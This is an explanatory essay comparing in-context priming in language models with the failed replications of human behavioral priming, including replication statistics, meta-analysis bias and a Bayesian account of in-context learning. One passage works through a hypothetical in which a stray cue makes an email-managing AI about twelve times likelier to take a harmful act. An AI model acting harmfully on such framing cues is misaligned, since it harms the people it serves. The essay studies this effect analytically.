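# In-context priming in language models and the failure of behavioral priming in humans

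## What priming is and how a language model reads a prompt

Priming is the effect of an earlier stimulus on the response to a later one. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, mostly by timing how fast people recognize words. In the 1990s some of them began to claim that stray words could even change how people act. Researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use the same term when a stray detail in a prompt changes a model's output.

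Using "priming" for both humans and language models causes trouble, as two experiments show. In 1996 the psychologists Bargh, Chen and Burrows had students unscramble sentences containing words about old age, and reported that these students then walked down a corridor more slowly than others. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the task with 120 students, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, had six models play a game in which each player either cooperates or defects (protects itself at the other player's expense). Each prompt included a picture unrelated to the game. One model, Qwen 2.5 VL, defected in about 60 of 200 rounds when the picture showed someone being kind and in about 77 when it showed someone being selfish. Four other models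 also defected more with the selfish picture, and one, LLaMA-3.2, showed no change. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are some way behind current systems.

### Four effects under one name

In a priming experiment, the prime is the earlier stimulus, and the target is the later item or task on which researchers measure the prime's effect. Most of the dispute concerns incidental cues, which are words, images or details that give no instructions or reasons relevant to the task. Examples include a picture of a selfish person and the word "grey" in a scrambled sentence about fabric.

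Semantic priming is faster or more likely processing of a word after a related word. Researchers usually measure it by reaction time in a lexical decision task, where a person sees a string of letters and presses a key to indicate whether it is a real word. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed twelve high school students two strings at a time and asked whether both were words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs such as NURSE and DOCTOR, and 940 for unassociated pairs such as NURSE and BUTTER. Both strings appeared together, but later experiments present one word and then the other. Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, used this sequential method with 25,163 participants in 19 languages. People recognized a word such as CAT about 31 milliseconds faster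 after DOG than after BUS.

Repetition priming occurs when a word is easier to process because it appeared earlier. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) asked 40 people to sort nouns into living and nonliving things, and showed each target noun four times with other nouns in between. Average reaction time fell from 648 milliseconds at the first showing to 539 at the fourth.

Structural priming is measured by wording rather than speed. English allows both "the woman gave the man the book" and "the woman gave the book to the man", and a speaker who has just encountered one of these patterns is more likely to use it in the next sentence, even with different words. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, trace the finding to work by Bock in 1986. An experimenter supplies the start of a sentence, such as "The student sent the", and counts how often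 speakers finish it with each pattern.

Behavioral priming, which many psychologists call social priming, is the claimed effect of an incidental cue on later, unrelated overt behavior, such as how long a student takes to walk down a corridor. The claim starts from the same theory as semantic priming. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) explains that this theory treats memory as a network in which activity spreads from one concept to its neighbors, so that "nurse" makes "doctor" easier to reach. Behavioral priming adds a step from an active concept to an act. Words about old age bring old age to mind, which brings slowness to mind, which supposedly makes the person walk more slowly. The reaction-time data don't support that last step, because a person can recognize "cane" a few hundredths of a second sooner and still walk at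 the same speed.

### Cue, instruction, evidence and nudge

Many things in a prompt change a model's answer, and most of them should. To illustrate, we can alter the prompt from Ong's game in four ways. The original prompt starts with the rules. If both players choose C, each loses 1 dollar. If both choose D, each loses 3 dollars. If one chooses D and the other C, the player who chose D loses nothing and the other loses 5 dollars. The prompt then gives a summary of earlier rounds, which was empty in the experiment, and asks for C or D.

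| Change to the prompt | Kind of change | What it gives the player |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of a selfish person, with no comment | Incidental cue | Nothing that bears on the choice |
| "Choose D in this round." | Instruction | A request to follow |
| "In all ten earlier rounds the other player chose D." | Evidence | A reason to expect that C will cost 5 dollars |
| "If you give no answer, D counts as your choice." | Nudge | The same options and losses, with D as the default |

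The test is whether a player who understood the rules, wanted to lose as little as possible and did what the prompt asked would have a reason to answer differently. Instructions and evidence both give such a reason. If a model chooses D after reading that its opponent always chooses D, it has used the prompt properly, and calling that priming would make the word meaningless. The default and the picture give no such reason. The default is a nudge, which changes how the options themselves appear, while the picture is an incidental cue, which is separate from the options.

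Published studies do not always observe this distinction. In another part of the same study, Ong shaded the table of losses, with mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, or the reverse, and called this color priming. Because the color is on the options themselves, it is closer to a nudge. The distinction also matters for the human evidence, because showing that a default changes choices does not show that an incidental word does. Yet according to *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the large literature on framing effects, which concerns how information is presented, helped psychologists accept that subtle cues sway behavior.

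Cues and evidence are harder to separate than the table suggests. People who attach a picture to a question usually intend it to matter. Ong's rules don't mention the picture, so a reader could reasonably take it as a hint about the opponent or about the kind of play the sender has in mind. If so, the picture is weak evidence, and the extra defections are a sensible guess. One of Ong's variants begins the question with "Ignoring the image", which removes most of the ambiguity. Without a control like this, researchers cannot easily tell whether a cue distracted the model or the model inferred something from it.

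### From prompt to next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision-language model, the kind Ong tested, also turns pictures into tokens. The context is all the text the model has received and produced so far. It can include a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deployed the model), earlier messages, documents and the model's own unfinished answer.

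From the context the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software then picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice favors the top candidates. If token *i* has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

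p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only C and D are in play, with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at 2 about 60 to 40. As the temperature approaches zero the model gives C every time.

Temperature therefore affects whether a priming experiment can detect a cue's effect. Suppose a cue raises the probability of D from 30 to 45 percent. At a temperature of 1, 200 rounds should produce about 90 defections instead of 60. At a temperature of zero, the model chooses C with or without the cue, because C is still more likely. Ong used temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3, and raised the setting for models that otherwise gave nearly the same answer every time. A defection rate therefore describes a model at a particular temperature, and a null result may only mean that the cue was too weak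 to change the most likely answer.

Researchers who can read the probabilities directly avoid the problem. Ren and Wang compute a margin, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus the logarithm of the wrong answer's, and define priming as the change in that margin between a word's first appearance and a later one. In the imaginary case, the margin of C over D falls from 0.85 to 0.20, although the most probable answer stays the same. The measure can therefore detect effects that users would not notice.

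A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and used to turn a context into probabilities. In-context priming is therefore a change in a model's output caused by an incidental cue in its context, with no change to its weights. The cue is lost when the context is removed, unless someone saves the text and feeds it back in. Further training does change the weights, and can affect the response to every later prompt. People have no such clean division between input and weights, because anything a person reads may leave some trace in the same brain that acts afterward.

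Developers first train a base model only to predict text, so when given the opening of a story, it continues the story. An instruct model has had further training to follow instructions, and most chatbots are instruct models. Ren and Wang tested both types, in matched pairs where they could, and found that they respond differently to repeated words.

"Priming" is an ambiguous term for language models, and the base model shows this most clearly. To continue a text well, a model has to infer what kind of text it is. "Once upon a time" makes a dragon more likely and a footnote less likely, and a reader would be right to infer the same. A list of words about old age at the top of a page is likewise evidence about the rest of the page. One result can therefore reflect any of three things: easier processing of related words, changed behavior, or an inference about what kind of text is being continued.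 In people, researchers can measure the first with a reaction timer and the second with a sensor in a corridor. In a model, all three appear as a change in next-token probabilities, and even a decision to defect is the production of a letter. Qwen's 17 extra defections could come from any of the three, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Effect size, replication and publication bias

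Studies of priming in humans and in language models both report results as effect sizes. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within groups, so a d of 1 means that the group means are one standard deviation apart. For Qwen 2.5 VL, the means differ by about 17 defections and the standard deviation is about 12.6, which gives a d of roughly 1.4. Ong reports 1.97, and the published values for the other four models that showed an effect are also about 40 percent higher than this formula gives, so they are not directly comparable with results from human studies. The standard deviation in Ong's experiment also measures variation between pictures, whereas in a study like the corridor experiment it measures variation between people.

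A close replication repeats a study with materials and procedure as near to the original as possible, to test whether that particular finding holds. A looser replication uses a new method to test how far the idea extends. Among 52 close replications of behavioral priming by independent teams, Mac Giolla and colleagues found none with a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce) in the original direction.

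Publication bias is the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null results. It inflates the average effect in the published literature even if every study is honest, and pooling those studies does not remove it. Research on language models is also subject to this bias, because a paper about a prompt that had no effect is less interesting.

### The question about AI

Language models now encounter a lot of text about AI. A system prompt may describe the model as a loyal assistant or as a dangerous machine under guard, and a user may paste in a news story about an AI system that deceived its makers. Some of this text is instruction and some is evidence, but much of it is irrelevant to the task. Exposure research, which studies how contact with words, images or media changes what people think or do, might help predict its effect. But this large body of research includes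 the behavioral priming findings that failed to replicate. If exposure that doesn't affect people does affect models, is this research a useful guide to how models respond to text about AI in their context?

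## Which human priming effects failed and which held up

### The walking experiments

Bargh, Chen and Burrows claimed in *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996) that words could change how people behave as well as what they think. In one experiment, students who had worked with words about rudeness interrupted the experimenter sooner and more often than those who had worked with polite words. In the more famous walking experiment, one group unscrambled sentences containing words about old age, and a comparison group unscrambled sentences with neutral words instead. An assistant in the corridor, who did not know which words each student had seen, used a stopwatch to time the student's walk over 9.75 meters.

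The team ran this experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and found slowing both times. *Elderly Priming*, a critical history of the finding on the Replication Index blog, gives the effect sizes as d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. A d of 1.04 would mean that the average student in the old-age group was slower than about 85 percent of the neutral group, which is a very large effect for a few words in a language task.

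The person timing the students with a stopwatch could have started or stopped it late, and the experimenter who handed out the sentences may have known which version each student had. In their first experiment, Doyen and colleagues timed the students with hidden sensors and used sealed envelopes to keep the experimenter from knowing the versions. The students who saw words about old age took 6.27 seconds on average and the others took 6.39, a small difference in the opposite direction from the predicted slowing.

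In a second experiment, with 50 new participants, Doyen's team created the expectations they had kept out of the first. They recruited ten students as experimenters and told half of them that the old-age words would slow people down, and the other half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter first tested an actor who behaved as predicted, and knew which version every later participant received. When experimenters expected people to slow down, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds after old-age words and 6.52 after neutral ones. When they expected people to speed up, the sensors recorded almost no difference (6.07 and 6.01). But the experimenters' stopwatch times were 5.80 seconds for the old-age group and 6.43 for the neutral group, because they made timing errors in the direction they expected.

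Expectations alone don't explain these results, since participants didn't actually speed up when the experimenter expected them to. Doyen's team concluded that the words may affect people only when the experimenter's manner suggests the same behavior. But the team tested each expectation on only 25 participants, fewer than in either of the 1996 experiments, so this result needs replication as much as the original did. The null result from 120 people is stronger evidence. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one other attempt to repeat the walking study, by Pashler and colleagues in 2011, which also failed.

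### What 15 people per group can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the usual target of 80 percent power. Detecting a small effect of d = 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, and detecting a medium effect of d = 0.5 takes about 63. Fifteen people per group are enough only if the true effect is about d = 1. Bargh's team reported an effect of roughly that size but had no reason to expect it in advance.

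If the true effect is d = 0.2, a study with 15 people per group will reach significance about 8 percent of the time. Groups that small differ so much by chance that only an observed d of about 0.75 or more counts as significant. That is nearly four times the true effect, so a significant result will exaggerate it. Because significance is so unlikely, two significant results in a row are surprising. Replication Index calculates that even with a true effect of 0.42, each of the 1996 experiments had only about a 20 percent chance of reaching significance, and the chance that both would was about 4 percent.

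The same arithmetic limits what a failed replication can show. With 60 people per group, Doyen's first experiment had 80 percent power for an effect of about 0.5. Its result is good evidence against an effect of 0.79 or 1.04, but not against one of 0.2. Ruling out small effects takes thousands of people, and researchers have recruited that many to test one famous finding.

### Professors, money and achievement

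In 1998 Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that students who had thought about professors for a few minutes did 13 percent better on a trivia test than students who had thought about soccer hooligans. *Priming Intelligent Behavior* (Shanks, Newell and colleagues, 2013) describes nine experiments with 475 people, none of which showed the effect. In the largest close replication, with 50 people per group, the professor group answered 40.5 percent of the questions correctly and the hooligan group 39.6 percent. Across ten comparisons, the data were between 1.7 and 5.6 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, a ratio known as a Bayes factor.

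Those ratios are modest, and one of the nine experiments shows why small samples leave doubt. In it, people who could earn money for correct answers scored 5.9 percentage points higher than people who could not, which Shanks and colleagues count as a real effect of incentives. The professor group also scored 4.3 points higher than the hooligan group, but that difference was not significant. With only 20 people per group, the experiment was too small to conclude with confidence that incentives improve scores but professor priming does not.

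Dijksterhuis's own team reran the study twice, without publishing the results, and found an overall difference of only 2 to 3 percent. Men showed an effect of 9.3 percent in one run and 7.6 percent in the other, while women showed almost none. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, developed this procedure into a protocol that Dijksterhuis vetted and 40 laboratories followed. Participants wrote for five minutes about themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan, and then answered 30 trivia questions. Across the 4,493 participants in the 23 laboratories that recruited enough men and women, the two groups differed by 0.14 percent, or about 0.04 of a question. The effect among men did not reappear either.

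This failure is more informative than most because five minutes of writing is a much stronger prime than a few stray words, one of the original researchers had approved the procedure, and the sample was large enough to detect an effect below d = 0.1.

Money priming is the claim that images or words about money change people's behavior, such as by making them less helpful or more persistent. When Rohrer and colleagues failed in 2015 to reproduce an effect of money on political views, Vohs, who had led the founding study, replied that the literature contained 165 experiments. *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* (Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks, 2016) tested whether the published successes were more numerous than expected. In the founding study and a later one that Rohrer's team had tried to repeat, 86 percent of the results were significant. Given their sample sizes and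 average effect, only about 55 percent should have been, even if money priming is real. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a pattern that appears when small studies are published only if they find large effects. Among the studies Vohs listed, results that only just reached significance were the most common.

By contrast, only one of the 42 replication results from Rohrer's team and a 36-laboratory project was significant, or about 2 percent. Vadillo and colleagues applied four methods to the original literature, and one gave a mixed answer because three very strong results suggested a real effect. They also took their studies from Vohs's list rather than a systematic search. A later meta-analysis by Lodder and colleagues, which statistically pooled 246 money-priming experiments, found a similar split. Results were positive in 62 percent of standard studies but only 11 percent of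 preregistered ones, in which researchers record their plan before they collect data.

Achievement priming began with a 2001 study that Bargh co-authored. Students who found words such as "win" and "succeed" in a letter puzzle found more words in later puzzles, with an effect of about d = 0.70. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 98 people in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*. The primed group found an average of 17.8 of the 30 hidden words, and the neutral group found 19.4. The 2001 study had found a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so Harris's team ran a second experiment with a delay on another 66 people. Both groups averaged 19.3 words. The two experiments had 93 and 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.70, but less than 20 percent power to detect one of 0.20.

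Other researchers tested achievement priming in workplaces, mostly call centers. In one experiment, employees who saw a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30 percent more money than those who did not. Chen and colleagues pooled eight such field results in 2021 and found an average effect of d = 0.68. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, note that openly setting people a goal has an average effect of 0.34. It would be odd if a photograph worked twice as well as telling people what to aim for. After Shanks and Vadillo corrected the selection of studies, the average across 13 experiments with 683 people was 0.64, and the smallest experiments again had the largest effects.

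### Seventy close replications

Each of these failures concerns one finding and leaves open whether the others are sound. Mac Giolla and colleagues therefore collected every close replication they could find, 70 replications of 49 findings. The replications included 30,372 people, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. The effect was smaller than the original in 94 percent of the replications and significant in the original direction in only 17 percent. The average effect fell from d = 0.72 in the original studies to d = 0.14 in the replications.

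Even that 0.14 combines two very different groups of replications. The strongest predictor of success was whether an author of the original study took part. Of the 18 replications that included an original author, 12 succeeded, and the average effect across the 18 was 0.40. All 52 replications by independent teams failed, and their average effect was 0.002, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.03 to 0.03. These independent results are what one would expect if no effect existed. Each test would still have a 2.5 percent chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, so 52 tests should produce one or two such results, but would produce none about a quarter of the time.

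Greater skill at running these experiments could explain the original researchers' results only if that skill were very rare, because more than 160 people worked on the independent replications. The successful replications were also small, with a median of 60 people, compared with 132 for the unsuccessful ones. A real effect should show up more reliably in larger samples. Preregistration points the same way, since only 1 of 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. A second analysis that allowed for repeated tests of the same finding still found the link with sample size, but not the link with preregistration.

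Independent teams had tested 35 of the 49 findings in the review, but they didn't choose them at random and may have picked results that were famous or that they already doubted. The review also left out within-person experiments, in which the same person responds after different primes, because most published reports lacked the figures needed to calculate a comparable effect size. It therefore provides little evidence about such experiments, which produced some of the effects that survive.

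### The defense of behavioral priming

Bargh replied to Doyen's study in March 2012 in a blog post that he later took down. As Replication Index reports it, he said that the experimenter in 1996 had not known which students were primed. If so, expectations probably did not produce the original result. He also made three objections to the new procedure:

- Doyen's team had drawn attention to walking by telling people to go straight down the hall. Their article says only that they clearly directed people to the end of the corridor, and the 1996 team had also pointed students toward the elevator.
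- They had put an old-age word in all 30 sentences, which could make people notice the theme and resist it. There is something in this. Only four primed students mentioned the theme unprompted, but when asked to choose among four pictures, the primed group picked the elderly person more often than chance would predict.
- Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. The team had surveyed 80 people about words they connected with old age and used the most frequent answers, though this does not show that slowness was among them.

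Cleeremans, one of Doyen's co-authors, said that the team ran another replication to address Bargh's criticisms and that it also failed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged leading researchers in the field to work together on rigorous replications, but they never did. Bargh told a journalist that he would not ask graduate students to work on stigmatized research and that he didn't think anyone would believe him.

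A more general defense is that priming might depend on moderators, which are conditions such as the person, culture or setting that strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect. A failed replication would then show only that the conditions were wrong. Many real effects do depend on conditions, but priming researchers often proposed the moderator after the main effect had failed to appear. In two studies in 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age words with neutral words and found slowing of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither of them significant. Their main result came from another group of participants, who had also thought about the Dutch Queen Mother and walked faster. In 2002, Hull and colleagues reported slowing only in people who scored high on self-consciousness.

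Moderators could explain the whole record only if all 52 independent replications had missed the right conditions by accident. The explanation is more convincing when someone names a moderator in advance and a test then supports it. Gender was named in advance as a moderator in the professor studies, but the test did not support it.

Meta-analyses provide the best quantitative argument for behavioral priming. In 2016, Weingarten and colleagues pooled 143 effects of verbal primes, and Shanks and Vadillo report the average as d = 0.31. In a larger meta-analysis in 2023, Dai and colleagues found a moderate average effect and concluded that it held up under advanced corrections for bias. They argued that many replications could fail despite this average because the effect varies from study to study. Defenders can also point out that the 35 findings tested by independent teams are only part of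 a much larger literature, as Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge.

Even Replication Index, which is strongly critical of the field, found some support for this defense. Its meta-analysis of 15 tests of old-age priming up to 2012 found a corrected average effect size of 0.42 (confidence interval -0.01 to 0.71). Given the variation between studies, the true effect in a new experiment could have been anywhere from -0.10 to 1.03. In 2012, then, it was too early either to reject old-age priming or to call it well established, as Bargh did.

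### What an average of published studies can show

A meta-analysis is only as reliable as the studies it includes. Suppose an effect does not exist, researchers test it with 30 people per group, and journals publish only significant results in the predicted direction. Every published study will then have an observed d of at least 0.52, and the average will be about 0.6. Adding more such studies will make that average more precise but not more accurate. The original studies reviewed by Mac Giolla and colleagues were about this size, averaging 63 people, and their mean effect was 0.72.

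That example exaggerates how many failures researchers would need to have hidden. With honest analysis, only one study in 40 would get published, but a publishable result becomes much easier to get if researchers can decide after seeing the data which participants to exclude, which outcome to report, or when to stop recruiting. Shanks and Vadillo point to two such choices in the workplace studies: one team removed four outlying participants, and another transformed its outcome measure. Either choice may have been justified, but readers can't tell without a preregistered plan.

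Several methods try to remove this bias. The precision-effect test (PET) plots each study's effect against its standard error, which is larger in small studies, and extends the trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. For the 13 workplace experiments, PET gives -0.71, which would mean that the photograph makes people work worse. This result is implausible and shows how crude the method is with so few studies. A second method, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, gives 0.30, with a confidence interval from -0.11 to 0.70. Shanks and Vadillo chose these two methods because they performed acceptably in simulations of similar literatures. An uncorrected average did not perform acceptably, since it detected a nonexistent effect 63 percent of the time under the worst plausible conditions.

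The result of the 2023 meta-analysis also depends on the choice of method. Replication Index's *Priming MAY Work (Dai …. Albarracin, 2023, Psych Bull)* notes that PET put the corrected average at 0.025. Because this was statistically different from zero, Dai's team used the estimate from a related method that gives higher values. This is a common procedure and doesn't necessarily reflect a wish to rescue the effect. But the conclusion is not robust, because the choice of formula changes it from almost no effect to a moderate one. Dai's team also did not identify conditions that reliably separate the studies that work from those that don't, which their argument about variation requires.

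Preregistered studies avoid the dispute over formulas because selection affects them much less. Their average effect in the 2023 meta-analysis was 0.02. Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses with large preregistered replications of the same effects and found that every meta-analysis had overestimated its effect. Correcting for bias narrowed the gap. When a corrected average and a large preregistered study disagree, the preregistered study deserves more weight.

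The published averages are hard to reconcile with the replication results. If Weingarten's average of 0.31 applied to the 35 findings that independent teams tested, a replication with 132 people would succeed a little over 40 percent of the time. By this rough calculation, about 20 of the 52 replications should have worked. The averages therefore show that researchers have reported many positive results, and perhaps that some of the effects are real, but not which ones. They do not justify expecting any particular effect to appear.

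### What survived

Researchers have directly replicated semantic priming many times, and Buchanan and colleagues' data from 19 languages show that it doesn't depend on one laboratory or language. The effect is also tiny by the standard used for behavioral priming. Harris and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one dataset that estimated it at d = 0.06, though they warn that this may not be typical. The famous behavioral effects were supposedly at least ten times as large. This is hard to believe if both kinds of priming start with one concept activating another, because more steps lie between that activation and a change in how someone walks than between it and recognizing a word.

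With a d of 0.06, an experiment that compared separate groups would need about 4,400 people in each. Researchers avoid this by testing the same people on related and unrelated words over many trials. Each person is compared only with themselves, so differences in speed between people cancel out and researchers can detect a speedup of a few hundredths of a second. A small effect can therefore be highly replicable.

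The independent replications rule out even an equally small average effect for behavioral priming, since the upper limit of their confidence interval is 0.03. Any single finding could still reflect an effect of that size that nobody has looked closely enough to detect.

Repetition priming also holds up well, and Ren and Wang found it again in 2026 with repeated nouns. But it tends to be narrow. Shanks and colleagues point out that the benefit of having read a word often doesn't carry over to a different font, or from print to speech. When words have influenced people without their awareness, the effect has usually lasted less than a second. These limits make it harder to see how reading "old" could affect how someone walks several minutes later.

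The most interesting effect that held up involves actual choices. O'Donnell and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and Loersch found that words such as "gamble" made people more likely to bet in a simulated card game. The word appeared just before the choice, and each person made many choices after different words. Incidental cues can therefore change behavior, but "gamble" practically names one of the two options. An undecided person needs only a slight push toward a response that is already available, whereas the word "grey" doesn't name anything that a student in the corridor was about to do.

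### Where the evidence stops

| From prime to response | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A word to recognizing a related word | DOG, then CAT | Strong, with many direct replications |
| A word to processing the same word again | A noun shown four times | Strong, but often tied to the same form of the word |
| A word to an immediate choice that it names | "Gamble", then a bet | Some support from within-person experiments |
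| A trait to the judgment of a stranger | Hostile sentences, then rating a man's character | Weak, since a large replication failed |
| A picture of success to performance at work | A race winner, then fundraising | Unresolved, with small studies and signs of publication bias |
| A stereotype or idea to a later, unrelated act | Old age, then walking speed | No success in independent close replications |

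The fourth row shows that a priming effect can fail to replicate even when it involves a judgment rather than overt behavior, and the judgment is closely related in meaning to the prime. In a classic 1979 study, Srull and Wyer found that people who had unscrambled hostile sentences judged an ambiguous character named Donald to be more hostile. Shanks and Vadillo report that a large replication project failed to reproduce this effect.

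Failures in behavioral priming experiments have removed the support for the claim that a brief, incidental cue reliably changes what people do later in an unrelated task. They don't discredit priming as a whole, because other kinds of priming experiments have produced some of the most dependable results in experimental psychology.

It is less clear why some effects held up and others failed. Those that held up usually appear within seconds, involve a response closely related to the prime, and come from experiments that test each person many times. The failed effects usually differ in all three respects, which makes it hard to tell which difference matters. An experiment that showed the word "gamble" only once, and waited five minutes before offering a bet, would begin to separate these differences.

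## How earlier words change a language model's next words

A language model generates each token of its response using everything in the context as input. A stray word can therefore affect the model's output much more directly than a scrambled sentence could affect a student's walking speed.

### How a cue reaches the output

Current language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which controls how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers. The query works roughly like a search request, the key like a label, and the value holds the information to pass on. The model compares the query at the current position, q, with the key of each earlier token, k_j, and converts the match into a weight:

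a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all tokens up to the current one. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, and the process repeats in each layer.

Every earlier token gets some weight because an exponential is never zero, though models learn during training to give many irrelevant tokens very little. No separate mechanism removes irrelevant words before the computation starts. The heads that find the useful parts of a prompt also process the useless parts. An instruction such as "Ignoring the image" leaves the image in the prompt and adds tokens that may reduce the image's influence.

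A cue can also influence the output without being copied, because it changes how the model represents later words. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* that a transformer represents the same word differently in different contexts. If "post" recently meant a job, that use affects how the model represents "post" the next time it appears.

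### Why the starting probability matters

How much a cue changes behavior depends on how likely the behavior already was. The natural scale for this is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

When there are only two possible answers and the temperature is 1, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores that the model computes. Adding 2 to one score multiplies the odds of that answer by e², or about 7.4, whatever the odds were before. The effect on the probability varies a lot:

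| Probability before | Probability after a shift of +2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

The same influence from a prime can therefore look large in one experiment and disappear in another. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) had this problem in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* when they asked GPT-3 whether strings of letters were words. The model was often so confident that no prime could make a visible difference, so they made the task harder by putting 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters.

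Percentage points can also understate important changes. A rise from 1 to 7 percent is small in points, but it makes a rare act about seven times as common. If the act is harmful and the model runs many times a day, the rise may matter more than a large change in a choice that was close to even.

Small effects also add up over a long answer. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a cue that raises the log-probability of each of 20 tokens by 0.1 raises the sentence's by 2, making the sentence 7.4 times as likely. Each sampled token also joins the context, so a cue that changes an early word can affect everything that follows, even if the cue has no further direct influence.

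### Inferring what kind of text this is

Attention explains how a cue can affect the output, but not why training would produce a model that responds to it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) offer a reason in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Documents in the training data tend to keep to one subject and style, so a model predicts the next token better if it infers what kind of document it is in. When the prompt contains examples of a task, the model makes the same kind of inference about what the examples have in common.

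If θ stands for a possible kind of text, the model's prediction is an average over the possibilities:

p(next token | context) = Σ_θ p(next token | context, θ) × p(θ | context)

A cue can change the last term, the probability of each kind of text, without giving any reason to act differently. Suppose a model is managing a company's email, and a base rate of 2 percent applies to the possibility that the text is a drama about a rogue AI. The context then includes a stray sentence that is 20 times likelier in such a drama than in ordinary office text. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 20:

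(0.02 / 0.98) × 20 ≈ 0.41, which is a probability of 0.41 / 1.41 ≈ 29%

Now suppose that the AI's next act is harmful 30 percent of the time in the drama and 0.1 percent of the time in ordinary text. Before the cue, the overall chance of a harmful act is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.7 percent. After the cue, it is 0.29 × 30% + 0.71 × 0.1%, or about 8.8 percent. All these numbers are invented, but they show how one sentence could make a harmful act more than 12 times as likely even though the text is still probably ordinary.

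In this calculation, a cue's effect depends on how well it separates one kind of text from another, not on how vivid it is. A word such as "computer", which is common in both kinds, would barely change the probability. A sentence 20 times more likely to appear in ordinary office text than in a drama would cancel the first cue and bring the probability of a drama back to 2 percent.

The formula assumes that the model averages over kinds of text. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises another possibility, that the model selects the single most probable explanation and predicts from that alone. The two versions differ sharply in the email example:

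| Context | Probability of a rogue-AI drama | Chance of a harmful act if the model averages | Chance of a harmful act if the model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One cue | 29% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| Two independent cues | 89% | 27% | 30% |

A model that selects would show no effect from the first cue and a jump after the second. Researchers who tested only one cue would wrongly conclude that such cues don't matter.

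### How good is the evidence for this account?

The most direct support comes from artificial data. Xie's team generated a small set of texts with hidden concepts built in and trained networks on them. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from examples in the prompt. They also shared some quirks with large models, such as being sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes performing better with no examples than with a few. These results show that training on coherent documents can be enough to produce in-context learning, even without attention, but leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text work this way.

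The theory also makes strong assumptions. *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024) explains that the proof that in-context learning gives the best possible predictions assumes a nearly infinite number of examples and text from a hidden Markov process, in which a generator moves through unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt with one stray word has nowhere near that many examples. The paper also describes some support from real models, since examples chosen using a concept learned in a smaller model also help larger ones.

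Later theorists relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an analysis of an idealized class of models in which the error from in-context inference is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components that could have produced the text and τ is the length of the context. With 1,000 possible components, this is about 0.69 after 10 tokens and 0.007 after 1,000. If real models behave similarly, the kind of text should be least certain in short prompts, where there is little other text to outweigh a stray cue.

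*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that it is still unclear how a model acquires these concepts during training and how a prompt leads it to the relevant one. Some results also look too crude to come from an inference about meaning. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) cites 2020 work by Kassner and Schütze, who found that a negated prime still shifted the predictions of BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, as if the prime had been affirmed. The account can explain some shift, because a negated sentence is still evidence about the topic, but it can't easily explain why "not" made so little difference.

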